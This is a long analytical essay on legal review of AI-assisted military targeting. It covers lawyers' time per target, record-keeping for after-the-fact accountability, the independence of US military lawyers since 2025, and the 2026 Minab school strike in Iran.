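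Vestner (2024), in *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation*, expects the use of AI to change the law by making some legal terms more definite, because targeting law leaves commanders wide discretion while AI needs precise parameters. This could well happen inside an armed force. If engineers enter a limit of five, officers may come to think that the law sets that limit. But one army's setting does not bind other states, and its own government can change it at any time. The adviser should treat such a number as policy and ask who chose it.

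Rules work better for narrower tasks that don't require weighing lives. Software can reliably check whether a building is on the current no-strike list, or whether a proposed strike needs corps approval. It could also hide the casualty figure until the staff had entered at least two alternatives to the strike.

### Safeguards for using the estimates

Asking staff about precautions before showing them the number is meant to reduce the risk of anchoring. For the building near the clinic, they would first record whether they could delay the attack, use a different weapon, change the angle of attack, warn people, or avoid the building altogether. The software would then estimate the harm for every feasible option. No published military experiment has tested this order, and officers in a hurry might type "not feasible" in every box. But the extra step is easy to fit in when a target is known two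 days ahead, and in the example the staff would probably have learned when the clinic closed.

The display should also show the range of outcomes. The commander needs to see something like this:

> A strike at 8 p.m. would probably cause no civilian deaths, but there is a 15 per cent chance of about 5 deaths and a 5 per cent chance of about 45. For a strike after 10 p.m., the mean estimate is 0.5 deaths, and the range is still to come. The estimates exclude injuries and the effects of a power cut.

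The figure of 0.5 is also a mean, so the adviser should ask for the outcomes behind it. A range is better than a single figure that matches no outcome in the simulation, although its percentages may be little better than guesses and some commanders will look only at the end that suits them.

The last sentence on the slide states what the estimate omits. A general warning such as "estimates are subject to uncertainty" gives the commander nothing to act on. If he reads that the estimate excludes the effects of a power cut, he can ask whether the clinic has a generator. The list of omissions needs to change with the target, and for a suspected weapons store it should always address secondary explosions.

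Of these safeguards, only comparing forecasts with what investigators later find can show whether the numbers are accurate. The Pentagon maintains that its process is rigorous and that it regularly updates the method with data on weapons and strikes, according to Defense Daily. Larry Lewis, the former government adviser on civilian harm, told Defense Daily that statistics on the method's effectiveness are practical and necessary because predicted and actual damage differ. Commanders also have a reason to want this comparison, according to an argument in Defense Daily. Correcting estimates that are systematically too high would free them to make strikes they now avoid, while correcting estimates that are too low would reduce the danger to civilians.

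Estimates of civilian harm are hard to check against the actual harm. If nobody can visit the site, investigators may miss people under the rubble and make the method look more accurate than it is. Rare disasters also take many strikes to detect. If each strike had a 5 per cent chance of killing 45 people, there would be about a 36 per cent chance of no such disaster in 20 strikes, and the staff might wrongly conclude that its estimates were too high. Commands would have to pool their results and count the same kinds of harm in their estimates before each strike and their records after it.

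The findings shouldn't be used to judge commanders by results. *Outcome Bias and Expertise* (Broude and Levy, 2019) explains that investigators may consider only the information available when the commander decided. But once a headquarters knows that its estimates for strikes near clinics are usually too low, later commanders have that information too. The division's legal adviser can therefore ask how many deaths investigators found after earlier strikes for which the software had predicted about three.

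## Giving the legal adviser time, access and authority to object

The division's legal adviser can ask how many people earlier strikes killed, but the answer is useful only if it arrives before the commander decides. She has no clearance for the intercepts, so she has had to rely on the intelligence officer's account of the one that mentions the building. She has had little time, and nobody on the staff can explain the system's score. She doesn't know who would listen if she objected and the commander wanted to go ahead anyway.

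An officer could answer most of the legal adviser's questions about the system without understanding its neural network. It would be enough to know when the supplier last updated the model, how often it has been right in towns and what mistakes users have reported. But that officer has to be on shift when the commander approves targets, because a help desk that opens at nine the next morning can't answer questions before a strike that night.

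### How commanders treat their lawyers

The Lieber Institute's *Legal Advice in Modern Aerial Warfare* summarises a study of the US and Israeli militaries by Craig Jones, a political geographer at Newcastle University, who interviewed more than 60 legal advisers, commanders and other people with targeting experience. During the Vietnam War, American air staffs locked lawyers out of the rooms where they chose targets. Lawyers first vetted planned air targets systematically in the Gulf War of 1990–91. Later, at the air operations centre at Al Udeid in Qatar, US lawyers worked around the clock beside lawyers from other NATO states. A former Israeli military lawyer told Jones that lawyers in planning meetings were unheard of in the 1990s, but that the military now "cannot move without them".

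Advisers from both countries said that commanders often ask them "can we go ahead?", as if lawyers could grant permission. One felt "more like a chaplain than a lawyer". Being asked for permission gives advisers influence, but a commander may then take a yes to cover more than the law. If the adviser has assumed that the intelligence cell checked a system's label, her yes means only that the strike is lawful provided the label is right. She should state that condition, because the commander may not realise there is one.

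Access depends heavily on personality. One prominent planner in the Gulf War had the lawyer on the targeting team sent away over what Jones calls a "clash of personalities". Other lawyers missed decisions because they were at the gym or on the far side of the base, and Al Udeid eventually moved its lawyers' quarters closer to the operations floor. Many advisers said their involvement depended partly on their own initiative, such as introducing themselves to the specialists, requesting more intelligence and asking to sit in on meetings. An adviser who works with an AI system also has to find the people who maintain the model, who may work for a contractor on another continent.

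A commander may ignore even an adviser who has access. In Afghanistan, one lawyer made it "crystal clear" to a commander that a strike on a convoy should not go ahead, because nobody had positively identified the target and children were present. On the lawyer's account, the commander wanted to strike and disregarded the advice. The vehicles were carrying civilians who were taking no part in hostilities.

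Jones published this summary in November 2021, before staffs had today's systems, and he gives no count of how often commanders overrode or bypassed their lawyers. People interviewed about their own jobs may also overstate their importance, but that probably doesn't explain why several of them described being left out or ignored.

### Minutes for each target

Imagine a large headquarters that keeps ten lawyers on duty around the clock, all reviewing targets. Together they have

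10 × 24 × 60 = 14,400 minutes a day

If a headquarters keeps ten lawyers on duty around the clock and the staff nominates 1,000 targets a day, each target gets an average of 14.4 minutes of a lawyer's time. If a new AI system triples the nominations and the number of lawyers stays the same, each target gets 4.8 minutes. To keep ten lawyers on duty, the headquarters would need at least 20, working 12-hour shifts without a day off.

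The best public figures for comparison are from the war with Iran, although they come from officials and officers and count targets struck, not targets reviewed. The table shows how much time the same ten lawyers would have had.

| Tempo | Targets a day | Minutes for each target |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the 38 days of the Iran campaign (more than 13,000 targets) | about 342 | 42 |
| First 96 hours of that war (more than 2,000 targets) | about 500 | 29 |
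| The rate that Central Command's former head said its system could reach | 1,000 | 14.4 |
| Invented case of tripled nominations | 3,000 | 4.8 |

Nobody has published the number of lawyers who worked on that campaign, so the last column is not an estimate of what happened. Lawyers also review targets that nobody strikes, which leaves less time for each. One adviser told Jones that he had given legal input on well over 1,000 targeting operations in Afghanistan, a total the lawyers in the invented headquarters would reach in a day.

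Lawyers also have less time per target than the average when many nominations arrive just before a meeting. If half of the 1,000 nominations arrive in the six hours before the daily targeting board, the lawyers together have 3,600 minutes for 500 targets, or 7.2 minutes each. That would be enough time for the division's adviser to look at the photograph and check the no-strike list, but not to wait for another drone pass or learn when the clinic closes.

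### What more time costs

To restore 14.4 minutes for each of 3,000 targets, the headquarters would need 30 lawyers on duty at any time, or at least 60 altogether. The US forces could find 60 for one important headquarters, since they have about 5,000 lawyers on active duty, according to *The Role of the Judge Advocates General and of Judge Advocates* (Baker, Altenburg and colleagues, 2025). But many military lawyers prosecute crimes, review contracts or draft wills, and to move from that work they would need clearances, training in targeting and practice with the system. Even then, 60 lawyers would learn no more about a target than ten would if its file contained only a score and a photograph. AI drafting tools could save the lawyers some time, but the drafts might contain invented or misapplied law.

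The headquarters could instead nominate fewer targets, by capping the list or raising the score at which the software flags a building. A higher threshold should also make a larger share of its flags correct. But the military would leave some real weapons stores standing, possibly including important ones, because the score measures how closely a building resembles a weapons store, not its military value. A shorter list may also leave out a similar target that could be attacked with less danger to civilians.

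Sorting by risk gives the hard cases more time and the rest less. Suppose 300 of the 3,000 nominations are hard cases, such as buildings near clinics or people whose status is uncertain. Reviewing each one for 30 minutes takes 9,000 minutes, which leaves two minutes for each of the other 2,700. If the sorting misses one hard case in ten, 30 hard cases a day get about two minutes each.

The building near the clinic could easily be one of those 30, because the target screen doesn't show the clinic. It would be better to sort targets by facts from outside the model, such as the distance to the nearest home or protected site and the date of the last check. The model's own confidence would be a poor basis for sorting, because a model can assign high confidence to a wrong answer. The lawyers could also thoroughly review 50 randomly chosen targets from the easy pile each day. In this example, that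 would turn up a misfiled hard case about every two days, often enough to show that the sorting has a problem.

Finally, lawyers could write standing rules for classes of target. A rule might allow attacks on mobile rocket launchers in open country, at least 500 metres from any building, while a crew watches live video. This saves time because the lawyer approves the rule only once. But no lawyer judges each case, so the class has to be narrow enough that cases rarely differ in ways that matter. The rule also depends on identifying launchers correctly. If software does this, the rule will be misapplied whenever the software is wrong, however well the lawyer wrote it.

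A sensible headquarters would probably combine these measures, starting with the cap on targets. Only a cap reduces the work without reducing the attention each target gets, and the commander can set it himself. He may not want to, because his superiors can measure his output by the number of targets.

### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

The Pentagon's revised targeting doctrine describes a future in which legal advisers would find it harder to advise on each case. The document is unclassified but unpublished, so outsiders know it mainly through a Bloomberg report, carried in The Straits Times as *Pentagon sees broader role for AI in setting military targets*. The doctrine's new chapter on the future of targeting predicts that AI will initiate actions while a human monitors, and says the speed of war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

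The same document warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight. It holds commanders responsible for following the law of war and the rules of engagement, whatever automated tool they use. In the later version that NDTV published, a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The chapter therefore describes what the Pentagon expects and doesn't by itself permit any strike. The phrase "initiates actions" is also vague. It could mean sending a drone to look again, which raises few legal problems, or starting an attack.

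If software starts attacks, they would go ahead while legal questions are unanswered, instead of waiting for an answer. Suppose the ten lawyers spend 7.2 minutes on each of the 3,000 targets and review only 2,000 in a day. If a person has to start each attack and the commander insists on legal advice first, the other 1,000 targets wait. If software starts each attack and continues unless someone stops it, those 1,000 attacks go ahead without advice.

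Advisers would have to do most of their work earlier. They would help decide which targets the software may act against, where, for how long, and what must make it stop. But they could not know in advance how many patients would be in a clinic on a particular evening. The person monitoring the software would have to notice how many there were, with no lawyer present and perhaps only seconds to intervene.

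DiNapoli (2026), a US Army judge advocate, argues in *The End of the Loop* that the Pentagon should stop asking whether a human is "in" or "on" the loop. DiNapoli's example is a driver using adaptive cruise control, who is in the loop if the loop is driving the car, but only on it if the loop is keeping a safe distance. An official could therefore say truthfully that a human is in the loop for a strike in which the human did very little. Like Bode, DiNapoli worries that the earlier stages are neglected, and would make meaningful human control the standard, established at several stages of developing and using AI.

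He is right about the phrase, and his approach fits the legal adviser's problem, since much of what went wrong with the building near the clinic happened before the meeting. But if control is spread over several stages, nobody may be responsible for it at any of them, so the headquarters would have to name the lawyer who checks each stage.

### Whether legal review is too slow

Breaking Defense's *Artificial Intelligence, Lawyers And Laws Of War* reports that General Mike Murray, then head of the US Army's Futures Command, warned a conference on the law of future war that there would be little time for legal review at the moment of decision. In Afghanistan, his lawyer always stood with him at the map, but in a future war, he said, "you're not going to have 30 seconds to stand around a mapboard". In an Army exercise, AI had already cut the time needed to move target data from satellite images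 to artillery from tens of minutes to tens of seconds. Murray asked how the Army would fit the lawyer in, but neither he nor the speakers after him had an answer.

Murray's argument is convincing for defence against incoming weapons, because nobody can hold a legal discussion about each of a hundred approaching drones. Armies already let some systems fire automatically at targets that meet pre-set criteria, including a gun that shoots down rockets and mortar shells aimed at bases. Lawyers contribute earlier, when someone sets the criteria. Automatic firing has its own risks, since the Patriot batteries that killed three American and British airmen in 2003 were in automated mode. Murray himself wanted a human involved in decisions to use lethal force against people.

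The argument is much weaker for planned strikes. Steven Lepper, a retired Air Force general and judge advocate, told Military Times (*Hegseth orders broad review of military legal system*, 2026) that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth "has offered no evidence" that lawyers hinder rapid battlefield decisions. The exercise that Murray cited isn't evidence of that either, because it measured how fast data reached the guns, not how long lawyers took. The division knew about its building two days ahead, but the legal adviser had only three hours because the staff didn't tell her sooner.

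Critics at a Washington hearing in September 2026 warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

The best reply to Murray is that lawyers can do much of the work before the fighting starts. They can update the no-strike list, agree on the rules of engagement, study the software's error rates and decide how much doubt requires another look. Jones describes a special operations task force in Baghdad that worked this way against the Islamic State. Each person who had to approve a strike, including the lawyers, held up a table tennis paddle, green on one side and red on the other. When every paddle showed green, the commander authorised the strike. An official who worked there said approval sometimes took seconds. The strikes had to meet set criteria, so some of the thinking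 had been done beforehand, but a few seconds leave no time to discover that the criteria don't fit the case.

Preparation helps less when the target is new. Lawyers have the least time to review strikes on such targets, although these strikes most need questioning. According to Jones, about 85 per cent of targets in the American-led campaign against the Islamic State, which began in 2014, were dynamic rather than planned in advance. His interviewees had high confidence in the intelligence on planned targets but often admitted serious gaps on dynamic ones. He also cites a Human Rights Watch investigation that found time-sensitive strikes tend to cause more civilian casualties than planned ones.

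A few minutes may be enough to review a target prepared in advance, if the adviser uses them to check what has changed since the last review, such as the building's use, the people nearby and the weapon. For a new target near civilians, earlier work won't have established those facts. If the staff can't establish them in time and nobody is under attack, the strike should usually wait.

### American military lawyers since 2025

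Advisers must also be able to give unwelcome advice without wrecking their careers, and critics say the US government has made this harder. In a statement of 21 February 2025, Hegseth asked for nominations for new Judge Advocates General, the most senior uniformed lawyers, of the Army, Navy and Air Force. He told reporters he didn't think the existing ones were "well-suited" to provide recommendations on lawful orders, according to the Associated Press. In a television interview quoted by Law & Crime (2025), he said he wanted "sound constitutional advice" from lawyers who did not try to be "roadblocks to anything that happens".

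In Duke University's *Is independent, nonpartisan legal advice from military lawyers on the chopping block?* (2025), Charles Dunlap, a retired Air Force general and judge advocate, called the dismissals unprecedented in his memory. Unlike political appointees, these officers are not expected to leave when the administration changes. In a letter to Hegseth, Senator Mazie Hirono and other senators argued that the dismissals appeared to break federal law. The statute they quote protects the independence of legal advice, including the advice that Army lawyers give to commanders in military units. The quoted passage doesn't mention dismissal, so the senators' reading is open to dispute. Even so, lower-ranking military lawyers could reasonably conclude that giving unwelcome advice is risky.

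Congress responded with a modest safeguard. If the defence secretary removes a Judge Advocate General early, he must tell the armed services committees within five days and give a reason (Defense One, *Pentagon would have to explain future JAG firings under NDAA provision*, 2025). Congress passed the compromise bill without changes, and President Trump signed it on 18 December 2025 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). One former judge advocate told Defense One that they feared the department would just give a generic reason.

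In March 2026 Hegseth ordered a review of how the services divide their legal work. His memo, the Department of War's *Directed Assessment and Alignment of Legal Functions* (2026), criticizes duplication, unclear reporting lines and the use of judge advocates for work that civilians could do. It recommends giving operational law and the law of armed conflict to uniformed lawyers, and contracts, patents and real estate to the civilian general counsels. It also requires every recommendation to preserve the independence that the law gives the Judge Advocates General. The services had 45 days to report and six months to make changes.

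Hegseth's stated aim was to free lawyers to advise commanders "in deployed environments where seconds and minutes count", according to Olay's *Hegseth calls for assessment, alignment of DOW legal functions, operations* (2026). That aim supports putting more lawyers near the fighting. Aaron Brynildson, a former judge advocate who teaches law, agreed in Defense One's *Hegseth orders ‘ruthless’ review of JAGs* (2026) that lawyers sometimes do work better suited to civilians. He hoped the services would maintain the number of lawyers and place them closer to commanders.

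Others distrusted the plan. Federal News Network's *DoD launches review of legal offices* (2026) reports warnings from experts that it could reduce the number of experienced lawyers. An unnamed insider told Defense One that the plan was probably a way to reduce accountability by moving legal decisions to general counsels, who are political appointees. For targeting, the text of the memo suggests the opposite, because it assigns the law of armed conflict to uniformed lawyers. The memo also puts a legal superior in charge of each lawyer's legal work. This could protect an adviser from a commander who dislikes her advice, but it offers less protection if the senior lawyers fear dismissal.

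As of early December 2026, there was no public sign of what the services had changed. In May, Hegseth had also announced a standing panel to review the whole military legal system, including advice to commanders. The panel reports to him, and the department's general counsel, Earl Matthews, oversees it. Baker and colleagues record that Matthews promised during his confirmation to respect the role of the military's independent legal advisers. According to Military Times, Hegseth had disbanded an independent panel of 13 experts that reviewed military justice and reported to Congress.

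In late 2025 the Air Force had 1,236 uniformed lawyers, nine more than a year earlier, and the Navy had about 1,030, some 30 more. But the Navy had cut its civilian legal staff from about 700 to 550, Defense One reports, and the Army gave no figures. In 2025 the administration also approved the temporary transfer of more than 600 military lawyers to work as immigration judges. That would equal about 12 per cent of the active-duty total, although some may be reservists. But *GOP lawmakers axe provision to limit the use of JAGs* (Novelly, 2026) puts the number shifted to such civilian roles in the dozens. Republican lawmakers removed a proposed limit on these transfers in June. A bipartisan proposal would have the GAO study their effect on readiness and morale (Novelly, 2026, *Congress wants answers on Pentagon’s use of military lawyers in civilian jobs*).

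A legal adviser's independence matters more when the AI system is opaque. She may have to ask a commander to wait because nobody can tell her what a score means, rather than because she can point to something concrete, such as a clinic in a photograph. That will be harder if she thinks her superiors regard lawyers as roadblocks.

### Taking an objection higher

Military lawyers often describe their role as "JAGs advise; commanders decide". Baker and colleagues add that commanders decide only between lawful options. But an adviser who thinks an option is unlawful can't veto it. Neither can the Judge Advocates General, who work in the administrative chain of command and don't advise commanders in the field on operations.

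The objection therefore has to go up the operational chain, from the division to the corps and if necessary to the combatant command, where a senior lawyer advises a four-star officer. An article of US military law that mainly concerns military justice entitles a command's chief lawyer to communicate directly with the chief lawyer of the command above. The division's adviser can therefore call her counterpart at the corps, but the article doesn't pause the strike while they talk.

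A division could require its staff to hold a planned strike if the legal adviser says that it would be unlawful, or that she can't tell because evidence is missing. The staff would hold the strike until the corps commander had heard from his own lawyer and decided. The rule would not apply when troops are under attack. Because only a legal objection should hold up a strike, the adviser would have to say whether she is objecting on law or on policy, a distinction that Baker and colleagues expect military lawyers to draw anyway.

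The rule has drawbacks. In a headquarters with 1,000 targets a day, if one in 20 were referred to the next level and each review took half an hour, the higher command would need slightly more than one extra lawyer on duty around the clock. Some targets would escape during the wait. In the Afghan case that Jones describes, the delay might have saved the civilians in the convoy, but the same delay would have let a real enemy convoy drive away. Commanders might try to avoid the rule by consulting the lawyer late and then claiming urgency. The higher commander might also be just as keen to strike.

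The rule would still have helped with the building near the clinic. The adviser thinks the division can wait until the clinic closes at 10 p.m. and is therefore legally required to. The commander worries that the enemy will fire the rockets at 9 and prefers to strike at 8. The adviser calls the chief lawyer at corps, who has clearance for the intercepts and finds nothing in them about a launch that evening. The corps commander orders the division to keep a drone over the building and wait until 10, unless the drone's crew sees people moving the rockets out.

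## Records that let a decision be checked afterwards

Suppose the drone crew sees nobody moving the rockets, and the division destroys the building at 10.20 p.m. In the morning, residents show journalists burst oxygen cylinders in the rubble and the bodies of two night porters. The building was the clinic's storeroom, and the crates that looked like rocket crates from the air held medical oxygen.

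Under the reasonable commander standard, whether a commander acted lawfully depends on the information reasonably available at the time. An investigator who arrives weeks after a strike can't tell this from the damage, and has to find out what the commander saw, what the system held but did not show the commander, and what the staff told the legal adviser.

If the drone crew reported rocket crates and no information available to the staff contradicted them, the commander probably made a reasonable mistake. If the system's database held the clinic's delivery records, but nobody searched them because the target screen had no field for deliveries, the staff probably failed to do everything feasible to verify the target. Or the crew might have reported "long crates, contents not visible", and somebody shortened this to "rocket crates" on a slide. The commander and his lawyer could then both have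 acted reasonably on a false statement. The rubble would look the same in all three cases, and after three weeks, what the officers have since learned will affect how they remember that evening.

### What to keep

A usable record covers the seven items in this table. The entries for the building are invented.

| Item | What to keep | Entry for the building |
|---|---|---|
| System version | Model and software version, the score at which it flags a target, the date of its no-strike list | Version installed nine days earlier; flags at 80 or above; list from Tuesday |
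| Inputs | The images and reports the system used, with dates, and what else it held about the place | Drone video, an 11-week-old satellite image, one intercept; delivery records held but not used |
| Output as displayed | A copy of the screen each person saw | 87 per cent, fourth of 30, a photograph, a note about lorries; no mention of the clinic |
| Caveats | The original words, and how far they travelled | "Lorries could equally be supplying the clinic"; absent from the slide |
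| Human changes | Who changed what, and when | "Long crates" became "rocket crates" at 4.10 p.m. |
| Legal advice | What the adviser had seen, her advice, its conditions and any objection | Lawful only if the crates hold rockets; objects to a strike before the clinic closes |
| Reasons given at the time | The decision-maker's own words, including the options he rejected | Protect the river crossing; wait until 10 p.m.; no patrol, because the street is too exposed |

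In this example, the entry for 4.10 p.m. tells the investigator more than the rest of the file. It also shows whom to interview.

The software has to save most of this automatically. If officers spent three minutes typing up each of 1,000 targets a day, the work would take 50 hours. If the software saves the version, the inputs and the screens, people need to write only the advice and the reasons. Even if that took one minute per target, it would use about 7 per cent of the 14.4 minutes that ten lawyers could give each one.

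It is easy to forget to save a copy of the screen as it looked when the decision was made. A live map refreshes constantly, so an investigator who opens it three weeks later can't see what the decision-maker saw. The unit also shouldn't be able to edit its own records, and anyone who finds a mistake should add a dated correction without overwriting the original.

Busy officers may paste the same sentence into every file. An auditor can catch this by comparing files, because identical reasons for 200 targets probably mean that nobody recorded the actual reasons for any of them. Officers who fear discipline may also record every conceivable doubt so that nobody can blame them later. If the same caveat appears in every file, it doesn't help a commander tell which targets are more doubtful.

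A complete record carries a risk for the commander too. With hindsight, an investigator can pick out one line about oxygen from thousands of documents and conclude that anyone should have seen it. The record therefore needs to show how long searching them would have taken and how much time the staff had.

### A record does not explain the score

The record can establish which version of the software gave the building a score of 87 and when, but not why. An explanation would have to identify what in the video produced the score and how much each part contributed.

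The record matters more than an explanation of the score when judging the commander. He never knew why the score was 87, so an explanation that engineers work out afterwards was not part of the information available to him. He could, however, have taken the lack of an explanation into account. Engineers need one to stop the software from mistaking another clinic's storeroom for a weapons store, and a government that wants the supplier to pay for the error would need one too.

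If the division has kept the model and its inputs, engineers can partly explain a score afterwards by rerunning the model with some inputs removed. For example, if the score drops from 87 to 52 without the data from the nights when lorries came, the lorries contributed heavily to it. If the supplier has retrained the model since the strike, the same test on the new version would test a different system. A language model may also word its answer differently on every run, so only a saved copy of the original answer shows what the legal adviser read.

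If the investigator asks the model three weeks later why it drafted a paragraph that way, the reply is newly generated text and may be wrong. The commander's testimony has a similar weakness because it is also given after the event. The file should keep what people wrote before the strike separate from anything people or software produced afterwards. It should also include what technicians told the lawyer about the system, because otherwise there is no record of misunderstandings like the one behind the false statements to the surveillance court.

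### Honest mistakes, careless ones and the state's responsibility

A commander who honestly believes he is attacking a weapons store does not intend to attack civilians. Under Article 85 of Additional Protocol I, attacking civilians is a war crime only if the attack is "wilful". The ICRC's commentary on the Protocol defines "wilful" to include recklessness (knowing of a serious risk and accepting it) but not ordinary negligence. The International Criminal Court generally requires intent and knowledge, which many lawyers think rules out recklessness as well.

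A careless commander can therefore breach the duty to verify targets without committing a crime under international law. His own military can still punish him, and in the US forces even a negligent failure of duty is an offence. In 2015 an American gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The US military disciplined 16 of its personnel but brought no criminal charges, because it found that nobody had meant to attack a hospital.

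A state can be responsible for a violation even if no individual is found guilty. Article 91 makes a party to a conflict responsible for everything its armed forces do, and liable to pay compensation for violations if the case demands it. If the division's staff could have read the delivery records and didn't, the state has probably breached Article 57, even if no officer behaved badly enough to punish. But if everyone did everything feasible and the mistake was reasonable, there may be no violation, and any payment to the porters' families would be voluntary.

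The Pentagon says that AI changes none of this. An official told Lyngaas that responsibility for the lawful use of an AI tool rests with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself".

Critics reply that this leaves a gap in accountability, because a bad outcome may result from many small risks that no one person controls. Suppose a supplier, an analyst, a lawyer and a commander each accept a 3 per cent chance that their part is wrong. If the errors are independent and any one of them would lead to an attack on civilians, the combined risk is 1 − 0.97⁴, or about 11 per cent. A court might well find it reckless to accept an 11 per cent risk knowingly, but each person knowingly accepted only 3 per cent. Opacity makes the problem worse, because each person can say they could not have foreseen the system's failure.

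The main argument against the idea that AI creates a special accountability gap is that large staffs acted on bad intelligence long before AI, and the law deliberately spares people who make honest mistakes. If it didn't, commanders might hesitate to act on any intelligence. Investigators can also look beyond the last person to approve the strike and examine earlier decisions, such as an official's decision to lower the score needed to flag a target or to cut the team that checked old targets.

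That argument works reasonably well when people know how often a system is wrong. It is weaker for an opaque system, because recklessness requires awareness of a risk, and a commander who was never told the error rate can plausibly claim that he wasn't aware of the risk. A record weakens that claim. If the file shows that the commander read "about 27 in 100 flagged buildings are weapons stores", he can't say he thought a flag was near-certain.

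### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Boys studied on the ground floor and girls on the floor above, according to accounts collected by Airwars (2026), an organisation that tracks civilian harm. The school had announced it was closing because of the war, but many bereaved parents said they had half an hour or less to fetch their children. A teacher who survived said the first missile hit at about 11.16 a.m. and the second less than a minute later. Amnesty International's *Amnesty's research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) reports that the provincial governor put the attack at 10.45.

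The school stood beside a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, on land that was once part of the base. The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* describes satellite images showing at least seven explosions along a line about 325 metres long, one of them at the school. The New York Times (2026) verified a video of a Tomahawk, an American cruise missile, hitting the base that day.

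Early death tolls were higher than later ones. In March, The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) gave at least 175, and *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (Bowman, Lonsdorf and Brumfiel, 2026) gave at least 165. Iranian state media reported 168 dead, which some outlets have presented as 168 children and 14 adults. In April the local prosecutor lowered the official figure to 156 after DNA tests on many of the bodies. He counted 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician and a six-month-old foetus. An Airwars assessment updated in October lists at least 157 people by name, including 123 children aged 13 or younger, though the same page still includes an older minimum of 152. The prosecutor's count and the Airwars list are the most reliable because both identify individuals.

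#### Nine months of investigation

ProPublica reported that President Trump said on 7 March, without offering evidence, that Iran had hit the school. Within days, American officials told reporters that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then announced a higher-level investigation led by a general from outside Central Command, which ran the war. Officials told Reuters (2026) that the investigation was administrative and that its results could support disciplinary action.

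An official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been struck. The investigators sent their findings to Central Command in April, according to a CNN report carried by KEYT. An official attributed the later delay to the need for further investigation, because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that in May Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, conceded that the inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile.

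In October, officials said the investigation had been nearly complete for several months, but Hegseth's advisers had told some Pentagon staff that they meant to withhold the report until after the November elections. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reports this account and the Pentagon's reply that the investigation was still going on. There was no public sign of the report by early December.

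#### How the school came to be a target

Most of what outsiders know about the cause comes from a Bloomberg investigation that drew on more than two dozen current and former officials, summarised in NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*. The US military had classified the whole compound as a Revolutionary Guard facility for years. Walls had separated the school from the base by 2017, and a 2018 satellite image showed a football pitch and painted play markings. Some American analysts noted the changes in 2019, but they did so in a system with no connection to the main database that informs targeting, and their notes never reached the people choosing targets.

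NDTV also cites a New York Times report that the people choosing targets had relied on seven-year-old satellite pictures that did not show the school. This is puzzling because a seven-year-old picture would date from about 2019, when the play markings were already visible on commercial images. The officials may have used an older picture, or nobody may have recognised a school in the one they had, and a record of the inputs would show which.

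The evidence about AI is thinner. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that officials told Bloomberg some Central Command personnel had relied too heavily on AI, especially the Maven Smart System, and had expected it to flag dated or inconsistent intelligence. If so, they made an error of omission. Palantir, which makes Maven, says it is not responsible for the data in the system or for finding faults in the intelligence, and that no evidence points to a failure of its software. One source said the company has since built tools to recheck the intelligence behind targets and flag inconsistencies. Central Command staff and Palantir seem to have had different ideas about who was checking the age of the intelligence.

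The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* relays a different account from three CNN sources, who say the Pentagon's target-development platform did contain alerts to re-verify old intelligence and that people ignored them for "expediency". Both accounts could be true if such alerts appeared on so many targets that staff stopped reading them. Legally, staff who saw no warning may have been negligent, whereas an officer who read a warning about this site and dismissed it to save time knew of the risk, which comes close to recklessness. A saved copy of the screen would show which happened.

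Calling the strike an AI error would go beyond the evidence. No authority has publicly found that AI selected the school or wrongly labelled it, and the false label appears to come from an old database entry that people failed to correct. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* acknowledges that the reporting does not establish that an AI system independently decided to attack. According to Bloomberg's sources, Pentagon investigators listed over-reliance on AI as a contributing factor, along with flawed intelligence and outdated images. Officials also mentioned a rushed timetable and cuts to the teams that protect civilians. This claim is more serious than what officials told The New York Times in March, when they called the strike a likely human error, but only the unpublished report could confirm it.

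#### The UN mission's finding of recklessness

In September a UN fact-finding mission on Iran found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. Reuters' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* reports that the mission found American forces had acted recklessly, knowing there was a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object, which it considered "more than mere negligence". The mission also concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile aimed at the base.

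The mission has strong support for its finding that the United States could have discovered the school. The building was clearly identifiable, the experts found no sign of military use, and the school had a website. It is much harder to establish from outside what particular Americans knew that morning, and according to Shalev the mission wrote to Washington three times and got no answer. "Reasonable grounds to believe" is also a lower standard than a criminal court would apply.

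The mission says the United States relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, a detail missing from Bloomberg's account as NDTV relays it. If the mission is right, somebody looked at the site shortly before the war, and the investigators should ask why that person didn't notice a school.

The White House and the State Department rejected the report. In the statements quoted in Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, they attacked the Human Rights Council, which set up the mission, without addressing the evidence about the building.

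### What Congress has asked for

Members of Congress have tried to use the annual defence bill to obtain the Pentagon's findings on Minab. The House Armed Services Committee's version would require the Pentagon to give the committee its final report within 30 days of completing it. The Senate's draft seeks to compel the release of that report and of other investigations into civilian harm. Negotiators were still working on a joint text in mid-October, according to The Straits Times.

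The House provision's 30-day period begins only when the investigation is complete, and the Pentagon maintains that it isn't. A fixed date would work better, with an interim report if the final one isn't ready. Giving the report to a committee also doesn't make it public.

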